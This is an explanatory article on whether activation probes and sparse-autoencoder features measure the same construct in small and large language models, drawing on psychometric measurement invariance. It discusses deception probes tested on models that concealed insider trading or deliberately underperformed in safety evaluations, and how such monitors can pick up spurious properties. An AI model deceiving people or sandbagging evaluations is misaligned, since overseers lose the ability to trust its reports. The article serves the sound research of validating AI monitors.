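# Does a Probe Measure the Same Construct in a Small Model and a Large One?

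## What are probes and SAE features, and what is compared when models differ in size?

A probe is a small classifier that turns a language model's internal state into a score for some property, such as whether a response is deceptive or a request is harmful. Developers and auditors like probes because they add almost no computation to running a model, and because people can't always tell from a model's text what goes on inside it. They also compare scores between models, often a small one and a large one from the same developer. This assumes that the score means the same thing in both models. Psychologists met this problem long ago when comparing two groups' average scores on the same questionnaire. They call the unobserved property behind a score the construct, and they call it measurement invariance when the score relates to the construct in the same way in both groups.

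### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The numbers that the model computes on the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer adds something to the list it receives and hands the sum on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give equations that come down to this, leaving out a rescaling step:

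h(after) = h + A(h) + M(h + A(h))

Here h is the vector for one token before the layer. A is attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and M is a small network that works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, and most probes read from it.

The length of h is the model's width. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used models with widths of 3,584 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B), 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5,120 (Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B). The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training sets.

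### The linear probe

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant offset. The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. To train the probe, a researcher collects examples with labels, say "harmful" and "harmless", runs the model over them, records h at one layer, and fits w and b so that the harmful examples score high. The usual method is logistic regression, which treats the score as the logarithm of the odds that the label is "harmful". A score of 0 then stands for even odds and a score of 2.2 for odds of about nine to one. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. Movement along it changes the score, and movement at right angles to it leaves the score as it was.

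The method works only if the model represents the property along a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that saying a model does this has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. Their clearest example is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, where the accuracy of linear probes depended on how the discs were described. The probes reached 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing "black disc" from "white disc", and 99% at distinguishing "my disc" from "your disc".

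A high score also doesn't show that later layers use the information a probe picks up, and the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, as Barez and colleagues point out. Tsatsos found the second problem in probes for harmful requests. They flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they were partly measuring whether a prompt sounded harmful.

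### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a small network that takes an activation vector h, computes a much longer list z = σ(Wh + b), and rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of z. In the simplest version, σ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of z, so that only a few entries are above zero for any one token. Each entry is an SAE feature, and its value is a linear probe score cut off at zero. Nobody chooses in advance what a feature should detect. Researchers name it afterwards, for example "deception", based on the texts on which it is most active.

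### A deception probe

The best-known probe for deception comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). In one of its two training sets, the model receives either the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers then supply a simple statement of fact as the model's response. The response has the same words in both cases, so any difference in the activations over those words comes from the instruction. A logistic regression learns to tell from these activations which instruction the model received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this design, explains that the last five tokens of each response are left out so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement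 turns out true or false. The score for a new response is an average over its tokens.

A probe flags a response as deceptive when the response's score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the probe gives four deceptive responses the scores 3.1, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.3, and five honest ones the scores 1.5, 0.1, −0.4, −0.9 and −2.0. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive responses that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of honest responses that do.

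| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the deceptive response scores higher in 18 of them. The two exceptions are the deceptive responses at 1.2 and 0.3, which both score below the honest response at 1.5. The AUROC is therefore 18/20 = 0.90, where 0.5 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

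Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for their deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their tests included settings in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses, unrelated to deception, would raise a false alarm, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a reproduction with the probe at layer 22 and 1,000 ordinary instructions to set the threshold. On a role-playing test, the reproduced probe reached an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses, which the paper describes as matching the original results on that test.

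Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions on a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and measured an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. The AUROC was 0.984 on one set and 0.374 on another, in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned. On that second set, honest responses mostly scored above deceptive ones. The gap between the larger model's 0.96 and this average of 0.689 does not show that deception is easier to detect in larger models, because the mix of test sets, the layer and the model family changed along with the size, and any of them could account for the gap.

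Thresholds are more fragile than AUROCs even within one model. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark, but the same thresholds caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

### What "the same probe" can mean

A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, but the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 numbers per token, so the dot product between them is undefined. Equal width does not help much, because training does not make the hundredth coordinate of one model correspond to the hundredth coordinate of another. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, swapped probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. On multiple-choice questions, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.48 on the other model, no better than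 guessing, compared with 0.966 on the model they were trained on.

Comparing models of different sizes also requires choosing a layer in each. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for the layer that best separates test prompts from prompts in real use. In the Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, this layer was about 96% of the way through the network. In those with 14 and 32 billion, it was 2–3% of the way through. Using the same layer for all four models, whether counted from the bottom or as a share of the depth, would have been a poor choice for one of the two groups.

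So when people speak of using the same probe on two models, they may mean any of three things.

A frozen probe keeps its weights, offset and layer when it is applied to another model. This makes sense when one model was made by further training the other. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had learned only to continue text, and applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models had been trained on the output of a stronger model. On the benchmark used to train the probes, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. *Represented but misread* (2026) likewise reports little loss between base models and their post-trained versions when the probe is applied at the tokens of the text under study. Models of different sizes are rarely related in this way. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same width, so a probe trained on one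 could be applied to the other, but the failure of transfer between Llama and Mistral gives little reason to expect a meaningful score.

A mapped probe also keeps w and b, but a fitted function first translates the second model's activations into the coordinates of the first. If g is the large model's activation vector and the map is linear, the score is w·(Tg + t) + b. This works for models of any two widths, but T and t become part of the measuring instrument. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M in this way. They worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about programming code and language, where retraining recovered the lost performance.

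A probe retrained on a second model keeps only the labelled examples, the type of classifier and the rule for picking a layer. Its weights and offset are learned again. Retraining works for any two models, and nearly all comparisons across sizes use it. For instance, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fitted separate probes to 20 models from five families. SAE features are also learned separately for each model, but two SAEs trained on different models have different dictionaries in no common order, so researchers must first decide which feature in one corresponds to which feature in the other.

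### Two claims about size

"The larger model is less deceptive" is a claim about levels, meaning average scores or the share of responses above a fixed threshold. Comparing levels requires scores with the same zero point and the same unit in both models. If a second model gave all nine responses in the example scores that were 2 points higher, the false positive rate at a threshold of 2 would rise from 0 to 40%, and the second model would look more deceptive even though the behaviour was identical. Retraining the probe does not rule this out. Logistic regression spreads the scores further apart when the two kinds of training example separate more cleanly, so a large model that represents the two instructions more distinctly can produce more extreme scores without lying more often.

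Some researchers draw conclusions about levels from the AUROC instead. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) infers from rising AUROCs that larger models are more aware of being tested. Manek found AUROCs of 0.756, 0.660 and 0.586 for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and writes that the larger ones "are less evaluation-aware by this metric". This inference is shaky even for awareness, where it has some appeal because telling a test from real use is at least part of what the word means. The two Qwen models with the highest AUROCs in their family did slightly worse than chance when Manek asked them which prompts were tests. The inference fails for deception, because two models can both have an AUROC of 0.99 even if one lies often and the other almost never does.

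The claim "this detector works at every size" depends only on how the scores are ordered within each model. Adding 2 to all nine scores, for example, leaves the AUROC at 0.90. *Did you lie?* (2026) offers evidence of this kind, with four lie detectors whose accuracy on prompted lies tends to rise with capability across 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The claim still assumes that the labels pick out the same thing in every model. A false statement is a lie only if the model has the truth available, and a small model will more often be simply wrong.

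Labels taken from the instruction have a related weakness because they don't always match what the model did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often they match. If a model lies at rate p under the deceptive instruction and at rate q under the honest one, and both instructions are equally common, the label "deceptive instruction" agrees with "the model lied" in a share ½[(1 − q) + p] of cases. A small model with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 gives 75% agreement, and a large one with p = 0.98 and q = 0.02 gives 98%. The same training recipe would then produce a fairly pure lie detector on the large model and something closer to an instruction detector on the small one, yet the two probes could have equal AUROCs. If "works" means that one alarm threshold can be used at every size, the probes' scores also need a common zero point and unit.

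## What does it take for a test to measure the same thing in two groups?

The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D) is a questionnaire with 20 statements, such as "I felt sad" and "My sleep was restless". People rate how often each statement applied to them over the past week, from 0 (rarely or never) to 3 (most or all of the time), and the ratings add up to a depression score. Women give higher ratings than men to statement 17, "I had crying spells". This may be because the women who fill in the questionnaire are more depressed, or because women cry more often than equally depressed men. In the second case, the statement raises women's scores for a reason unrelated to depression.

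Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues (2013), in *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, examined the answers of about 4,600 people, ranging from students to patients with diagnosed depression. Women scored higher on 16 of the 20 items. Sex accounted for 7% of the variation in the crying item and at most 4% in any other. When the researchers compared men and women with the same total score, only the crying item still showed a marked difference. Both sexes mostly answered 0 on that item at levels of depression up to slightly above average. Above that level, women's answers rose faster. The most depressed women tended to answer 2 or 3, while the most depressed men tended to answer 1.

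This comparison is a little rough because the researchers judged the gap by eye and matched men with women on a total score that includes the crying item. A better comparison would match people on depression itself, but nobody can observe that directly.

### Meredith's definition

The psychometrician William Meredith defined measurement invariance in 1993 in terms of that unobserved quantity. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against giving AI systems tests made for humans, restate his condition as follows, with a change of letter:

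F(X | η = y, g) = F(X | η = y)

X stands for a person's answers and g for the group, here men or women. η (eta) is the latent variable, which represents depression in the statistical model, and y is any value η can take. F is the distribution of the answers, meaning how common each possible answer is. The formula means that equally depressed men and women are equally likely to give any particular answer, so once you know how depressed someone is, knowing their sex does not help you predict their answers.

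The definition doesn't require men and women to be equally depressed. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance makes two groups' scores comparable, not equal. Invariance must hold at every level of depression, so the crying item violates it even though mildly depressed men and women answer alike. It must also hold for the whole distribution of answers, so it fails if women's answers have the same average as those of equally depressed men but vary more.

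### The factor model

To test the definition, researchers need a model of how answers depend on η. The usual one is a straight line with an error term:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer to one item, which psychometricians call an indicator. The loading λ is how much the expected answer rises for each one-unit increase in η, and the intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a funeral that week. Since depression has no natural unit or zero point, researchers set both by convention, for example by giving men an average η of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

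The loadings leave a trace in the data because items that depend on the same η rise and fall together. If the errors of two items are unrelated, the covariance of their answers (a measure of how far they vary together) is

cov(x₁, x₂) = λ₁λ₂ψ

where ψ is the variance of η. Suppose ψ is 1 and three items have covariances of 0.48 (items 1 and 2), 0.40 (1 and 3) and 0.30 (2 and 3). Then λ₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so λ₁ is 0.8, and the other two loadings come out at 0.6 and 0.5. The averages carry the rest of the information. An item's average in a group is τ + λα, where α is the group's average η.

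The straight line is only an approximation for ratings that run from 0 to 3. For such data, researchers often use a version of the model that replaces intercepts with thresholds, the points at which people move from one answer to the next. The reasoning below is the same for both versions.

### The ladder of conditions

Researchers rarely test Meredith's condition all at once. They start with a weak requirement and add to it.

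Configural invariance means that the same items depend on the same latent variables in both groups. It would fail if crying went with sadness in women but with anger in men, because the crying item would then measure a different construct in men. Carleton and colleagues list a 2004 analysis of the CES-D that found three latent variables in men and four in women. Crying depended on the same latent variable as "I felt sad" in the men, and the same one as "I felt depressed" in the women. Some of that difference may be noise, since researchers have proposed more than 20 structures for this questionnaire. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, configural invariance alone is not enough to compare any numbers between groups.

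Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that one unit of depression raises the score on a given item by the same amount in men and women. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether depression increases faster with age in men, but they still can't compare averages. The crying item in Carleton's data seems to fail this requirement, because the gap between men's and women's answers grows with depression. The researchers therefore warn against subtracting a point from every woman's total, which would correct too much for women with little depression and too little for women with a lot.

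Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. A man and a woman who are equally depressed then have the same expected answer on every item, so a difference in average scores reflects a difference in average depression. If only the crying item has a higher intercept for women, they score higher on it than equally depressed men, by the same amount at every level of depression. *A longitudinal evaluation of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression scale (CES-D)* reports a constant gap of this kind on the crying item in patients with rheumatoid arthritis, both between women and men and between younger and older patients. *Can Gender and Age Impact on Response Pattern of Depressive Symptoms* also singled out crying, together with loss of interest in sex, in college students' answers to the Beck Depression Inventory.

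The table shows the two kinds of failure, using invented numbers for the expected answer to the crying item. Men have an intercept of 0.3 and a loading of 0.4. Women have a loading of 0.8 in one column and an intercept of 0.7 in the other.

| Depression (η) | Men | Women, higher loading | Women, higher intercept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

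At level 1 both failures produce the same gap of 0.4, so we can't tell which one is present from a sample in which everyone is about equally depressed. This may partly explain why Carleton's mixed sample and the arthritis patients gave different results, although the two studies also used different methods.

Strict invariance adds equal error variances. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that most applied studies don't test it because comparisons of average η don't depend on it. But it matters for counting people above a cut-off. Suppose a clinic follows up everyone who scores at least two standard deviations above the men's average. If scores follow a bell curve, it will follow up 2.3% of men. If women are just as depressed, but larger errors make the standard deviation of their scores 25% greater, it will follow up 5.5% of women.

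### How researchers test the conditions

The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. A program fits the factor model to both groups at once, choosing the loadings, intercepts and variances that best reproduce the observed averages and covariances. A statistic called χ² (chi-square) measures the remaining mismatch. In the configural model, each group has its own loadings and intercepts. The metric model has one set of loadings for both groups, and the scalar model also has one set of intercepts. The models are nested, meaning each is a special case of the one before, so adding an equality can never improve the fit. If the added equalities are true, χ² should rise by roughly the number of equalities, and a much larger rise is evidence against them.

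*A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students' perception, motivation, and performance* compares male and female students in computational thinking and gives typical results.

| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | CFI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | 267.65 | 160 | 0.977 |
| Metric | 281.60 | 170 | 0.976 |
| Scalar | 351.75 | 185 | 0.966 |

Each equality adds one degree of freedom. Ten equalities among the loadings raised χ² by 13.95, and an increase that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Fifteen equalities among the intercepts raised it by 70.15, and an increase that large would almost never occur by chance, so scalar invariance fails by this criterion.

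The researchers accepted it anyway because of the figures in the last column. With a large enough sample, a χ² test will detect differences too small to matter, so many researchers rely on the comparative fit index (CFI) instead. The CFI compares the model's misfit with that of a model in which no two items are related, and its best possible value is 1. Under the usual rule, which draws on work by Cheung and Rensvold (2002) and Chen (2007), a condition fails if imposing it lowers the CFI by more than about 0.01. In the student data the CFI dropped by 0.010, which is at the limit. So whether researchers can compare the average scores of these male and female students depends on which convention they follow.

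Other fit indices have their own cutoffs. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a questionnaire about five-year-olds' teeth, allows a change of 0.015 in the RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom. For the SRMR, which measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations, it allows 0.030 when testing loadings and 0.010 when testing intercepts. It also says there is no consensus on which indices or cutoffs to use. All these indices describe the fit of the whole model, so one bad item in a long questionnaire may barely change them. When a condition fails, researchers often look for the items responsible and let only those differ between the groups, which is called partial invariance.

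### Differences that no test can find

Because η has no natural zero or unit, some violations of invariance look exactly like real differences between the groups.

Suppose three items each have a loading of 0.5, and the average answers are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 for men and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 for women. One explanation is that the intercepts are equal and women's average η is 0.4 higher than men's, which raises each item's average by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Another is that women are no more depressed than men but report every symptom more readily, so all three intercepts are 0.2 higher. Both explanations predict the same averages and covariances, so a larger sample would not help to choose between them.

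When items have different loadings, intercept shifts proportional to those loadings look the same as a real difference in average η. With loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, shifts of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.20 look the same as a rise of 0.4 in average η. A test for scalar invariance can only detect departures from this proportion. It could therefore detect a shift in the crying item alone, but not a general readiness to report symptoms that raises every item in proportion to its loading.

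The loadings have the same problem. *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables* (Klößner and Klopp, 2017) gives an example with six items. In the first group, the loadings were 0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, and the variance of η was 1. In the second group, every loading was 4/7 as large, and the variance of η was 1.3. The first two items in the second group therefore have a covariance of 0.400 × 0.514 × 1.3 = 0.267. But the first group's loadings give the same covariance if the variance of η is 0.4245, since 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4245 is also 0.267. The same is true of every other pair of items.

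Klößner and Klopp simulated 1,000 datasets of this kind with 500 people in each group. A χ² test at the 5% level rejected equal loadings in 57 of them. It rejected them in 55 when the loadings were equal, so the test had no power against this violation. A researcher who accepted equal loadings because the test didn't reject them would conclude that the second group varies less than half as much as the first in the latent variable, when in fact it varies 30% more. Klößner and Klopp write that the choice between the two descriptions has to rest on reasons from outside statistics.

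They also conclude that researchers can use the data to sort items into sets whose loadings keep the same proportions in both groups, but usually can't tell which set stayed the same. If half the items on a questionnaire changed and half did not, the statistics would look the same whichever half changed. Researchers therefore need an anchor, an item that they have independent reasons to think works the same way in both groups. With only one item, they can't test whether it works the same way, because any difference in the answers could come from the item or from the people.

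### Why invariance is not validity

A test can meet all these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition of validity by Borsboom and colleagues (2004), under which a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Neither part follows from invariance. Suppose all 20 statements of a depression questionnaire really measured willingness to complain, and did so in the same way for men and women. The questionnaire would pass at every level, so researchers could compare the two groups' average willingness to complain, but not their average depression.

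A questionnaire can produce orderly data even when it has no subject. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (2020) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered questions about whether they could change how "gavagai" they were. "Gavagai" is a nonsense word that replaced "intelligence" in an established questionnaire. The answers had a clear factor structure, and the items correlated strongly with one another. A likely reason is that someone who agrees with one item tends to agree with the next, whatever the items are about.

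A measure can also fail an invariance test and still be valid within each group. For example, a Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer are both valid, but their loadings and intercepts differ, so their readings are not comparable until someone converts them. Sühr and colleagues regard invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between groups, though some researchers dispute this.

### Questionnaires given to language models

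Researchers have given many human questionnaires to language models and often read the scores as personality traits. These studies use written answers, not activations, but they are the most direct application of the theory to language models so far. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent with thresholds, before anyone compares the average scores of people and models. Lin adds that comparisons between models may need the same check. Sühr and colleagues give an example of why. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so further training on legal questions can raise a model's average considerably. If the average is supposed to measure general intelligence, that model then scores higher than an equally intelligent model without that training.

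Similar averages are weak evidence that a questionnaire works the same way in models and people. In the reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, human averages on the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits, lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model can score in that range without having any personality. If it answers "agree a little" to everything, it gets 4 points on an item about being outgoing and 2 on an item about being quiet, which is scored in reverse, so its average is 3. Lin cites work in which models contradicted themselves this way, endorsing both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Lin also cites a factor analysis by Peereboom and colleagues (2025) in which the items grouped mainly by scoring direction instead of by content.

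Sühr and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times and estimated the loadings. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" has a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. This is a fairly weak test of the questionnaire because all 100 runs used the same model with the same instructions and differed only through random sampling. There is little reason to expect such runs to differ in open-mindedness, and Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. However, they report that assigning the model different personas did not produce invariance either.

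Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, got a better source of variation by giving four newer models information about real people and asking the models to answer as those people would. They compared the results with the people's own answers, using a related method that works with networks of correlated items. In one of their two personality studies, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five expected groups of items however much information it received, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in only one condition. None of the comparisons between people and models reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. Correcting each item's average removed most of the difference in mean trait scores but hardly improved the match between individual people's answers and the model's, as one would expect if people and models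 differed in more than their intercepts.

Many studies of questionnaires report internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a scale correlate, and it gives little warning of such failures. The usual index is Cronbach's α, a different quantity from the average α above. For k items with an average correlation of r it is approximately

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Carleton and colleagues' student sample, the 20 items of the CES-D had an average correlation of 0.34, which gives a standardized Cronbach's alpha of 0.91. Most researchers would call that excellent, yet Carleton and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire measures several things and settled on a version with three latent variables. A long scale can have a high alpha even when the correlations between its items are only moderate.

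Language models can raise the index further by answering too uniformly. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of 263 Lithuanian employees. The models used less of the rating scale than the employees had. The standard deviation within each respondent was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the employees. The models' answers were also too coherent, which inflates reliability figures. On a work engagement scale, the loadings of 10 of the 37 models matched the human loadings no better than if the items had been shuffled at random.

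Questionnaires written for people may measure the wrong traits in models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their answers produced five scales, with Cronbach's α from 0.930 to 0.974 and nearly the same loadings in both halves of the data. But a strict factor model had a CFI of 0.528 and a looser one had 0.646, both well below the common minimum of 0.90. Contreras notes that poor fit is typical of broad personality questionnaires, and 25 models are a small sample for so many items. Even so, neither factor model fits well enough to serve as the configural model that the multi-group method needs.

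Contreras also collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests from the same models and had people rate a sample of them for the five traits. Three language models judged all of the responses. The human ratings correlated 0.51 on average with the judges' ratings, so the models differed in ways that observers could agree on. The human ratings correlated 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, that correlation was −0.14.

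## How can the test be set up when the two groups are models?

A multi-group factor analysis needs respondents, indicators and groups. With probes, these roles can be filled in two sensible ways. In the response layout, each response is a respondent, and its scores from several detectors are the indicators. In the model layout, each model is a respondent, and the prompts are the indicators, like questions on an exam.

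| | Questionnaire | Response layout | Model layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | People | Single responses | Models |
| Indicators | Statements | Detectors | Prompts |
| Groups | Men and women | A small and a large model | Small models and large models |

Nobody seems to have published a multi-group factor analysis of activation probes, or a test of them for differential item functioning (DIF), which is when a single item behaves differently in two groups. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write that researchers discuss invariance and DIF mainly in connection with using language models to test people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) suggested using a multi-group factor analysis to compare groups of models, such as Llama and GPT models, but did not run one because no model's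 answers fitted any factor model of human personality.

### What each layout can answer

The response layout tests whether equally deceptive responses from two particular models get the same scores from each detector. It needs many responses, but these are easy to generate. *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* cites a figure of at least 200 respondents per group, which questionnaire researchers often want. *Did you lie?* comes close to having the right data, since it ran four detectors on a test set of about 5,000 honest and lying responses. It compared the detectors' accuracy, but a factor analysis would need only the four scores for each response.

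*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) did something similar with written answers. It had 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answer questionnaires on behalf of the same 272 people. The models reproduced the correlations between scales in the human data but exaggerated them.

We can't learn much about size in general from a response layout with two models. Even within one family, a large and a small model may differ in training data or in how the developer taught them to follow instructions, and either difference could cause a failure.

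The model layout suits questions about size better. It tests whether a prompt gets different scores from small and large models that are equally deceptive overall. The scores could differ because, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) suggests, a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

Finding enough models is difficult. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 benchmark questions, but they only needed to know which answers were correct. A probe study needs access to each model's activations and usually a new probe for each model. Wu and Wei's study of safety probes used 20 models. With 15 small models and 15 large ones, the difference between the groups' average scores on any one prompt has a standard error of √(2/15) = 0.37 standard deviations.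 The true difference must be about one standard deviation for an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 1.7 after a correction for testing 400 prompts. Differences in loadings are even harder to detect. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that when items far outnumber models, estimates of item properties become noisy, especially estimates of the property that corresponds to a loading.

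Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used a version of the model layout on written responses. From results for 81 models on 398 harmful requests, they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Among models with a similar overall tendency to refuse, the two developers' models still differed on 13 requests. Only one difference remained when the researchers matched the models separately for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. One explanation is that the overall score mixed several tendencies, so models with the same score could differ in the tendency that mattered for a given request. A deception score that mixes lying with role-play could produce false DIF in the same way. Stewart and colleagues do not rule out real differences between developers, and they note that models from one developer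 are not independent respondents because they share training methods.

Where DIF does occur, it can be large. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also used models as respondents, but its groups were languages. On average, 48% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark showed DIF between English and another language. Across this benchmark and a general knowledge test, the flagged items shifted by the equivalent of roughly 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

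### How many detectors the response layout needs

The test needs more than one probe, because a difference in a single probe's scores could come from the probe or from the responses. A single questionnaire item has the same problem. *Common Factor Structure of the Ten Subtest Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale–Fourth Edition* notes that a latent variable with a single indicator can be estimated only if the researcher fixes the error variance at an arbitrary value, which means deciding in advance how reliable the indicator is.

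More detectors help because each new one adds covariances with all the others. According to a tutorial by UCLA's Office of Advanced Research Computing, p detectors give p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances. These must be enough to determine p loadings and p error variances once the variance of the latent variable is set to 1.

| Detectors | Variances and covariances | Unknowns | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
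| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

With three detectors, a one-factor model can fit almost any data exactly, so a test of configural invariance will almost never fail. We can still test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal in the two models being compared. Testing whether a single latent variable explains the scores requires at least four detectors, and a fifth leaves some room to revise the factor model if it fits poorly.

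The count assumes that the detectors' errors are uncorrelated. *Identification* (Kenny, 2012) requires at least three indicators with uncorrelated errors for each construct, or two if their loadings are assumed equal. Assuming equal loadings would leave nothing to test here, because any change in the common loading would look like a change in the variance of deceptiveness.

### Which detectors to combine

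Training five probes on the same data at five layers is a bad way to get five detectors, though it is the easiest, because the probes would share their mistakes.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that probes can pick up an irrelevant property when the training data links it to the target. Klein trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using data in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Editing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in Qwen2.5-7B, and by 25% to 63% in Gemma-2-9B. All of these probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. The effect was much weaker when the two opinions were unrelated in the training data. In other experiments, the training data linked sentiment to whether the reviewer wrote in the first person,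 and probes learned to rely on that, although the two are unrelated in ordinary reviews. Probes trained on the same flawed data are therefore likely to pick up the same irrelevant property.

A factor analysis cannot separate the construct from another property if every detector responds to both. Natarajan and colleagues found that their basic deception probe often flagged harmless fiction. Suppose three probes in a small model each load 0.6 on deceptiveness and 0.6 on fictional style, and that these properties are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Every pair of probes then has a covariance of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. A single latent variable fits these covariances perfectly, but half of its variance comes from fictional style.

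Now suppose the large model separates the two properties more, so each probe's weight on fictional style drops to 0.2. The covariances between probes fall to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Because they all fall by the same proportion, equal loadings would still fit, and the change would look like less variation in deceptiveness. Adding a judge model that ignores fictional style would expose the problem. If the judge also has a loading of 0.6 on deceptiveness, its covariance with each probe is 0.36 in both models. Equal loadings require every covariance to change by the same factor, but the covariances between probes fall by 44% while those with the judge stay the same.

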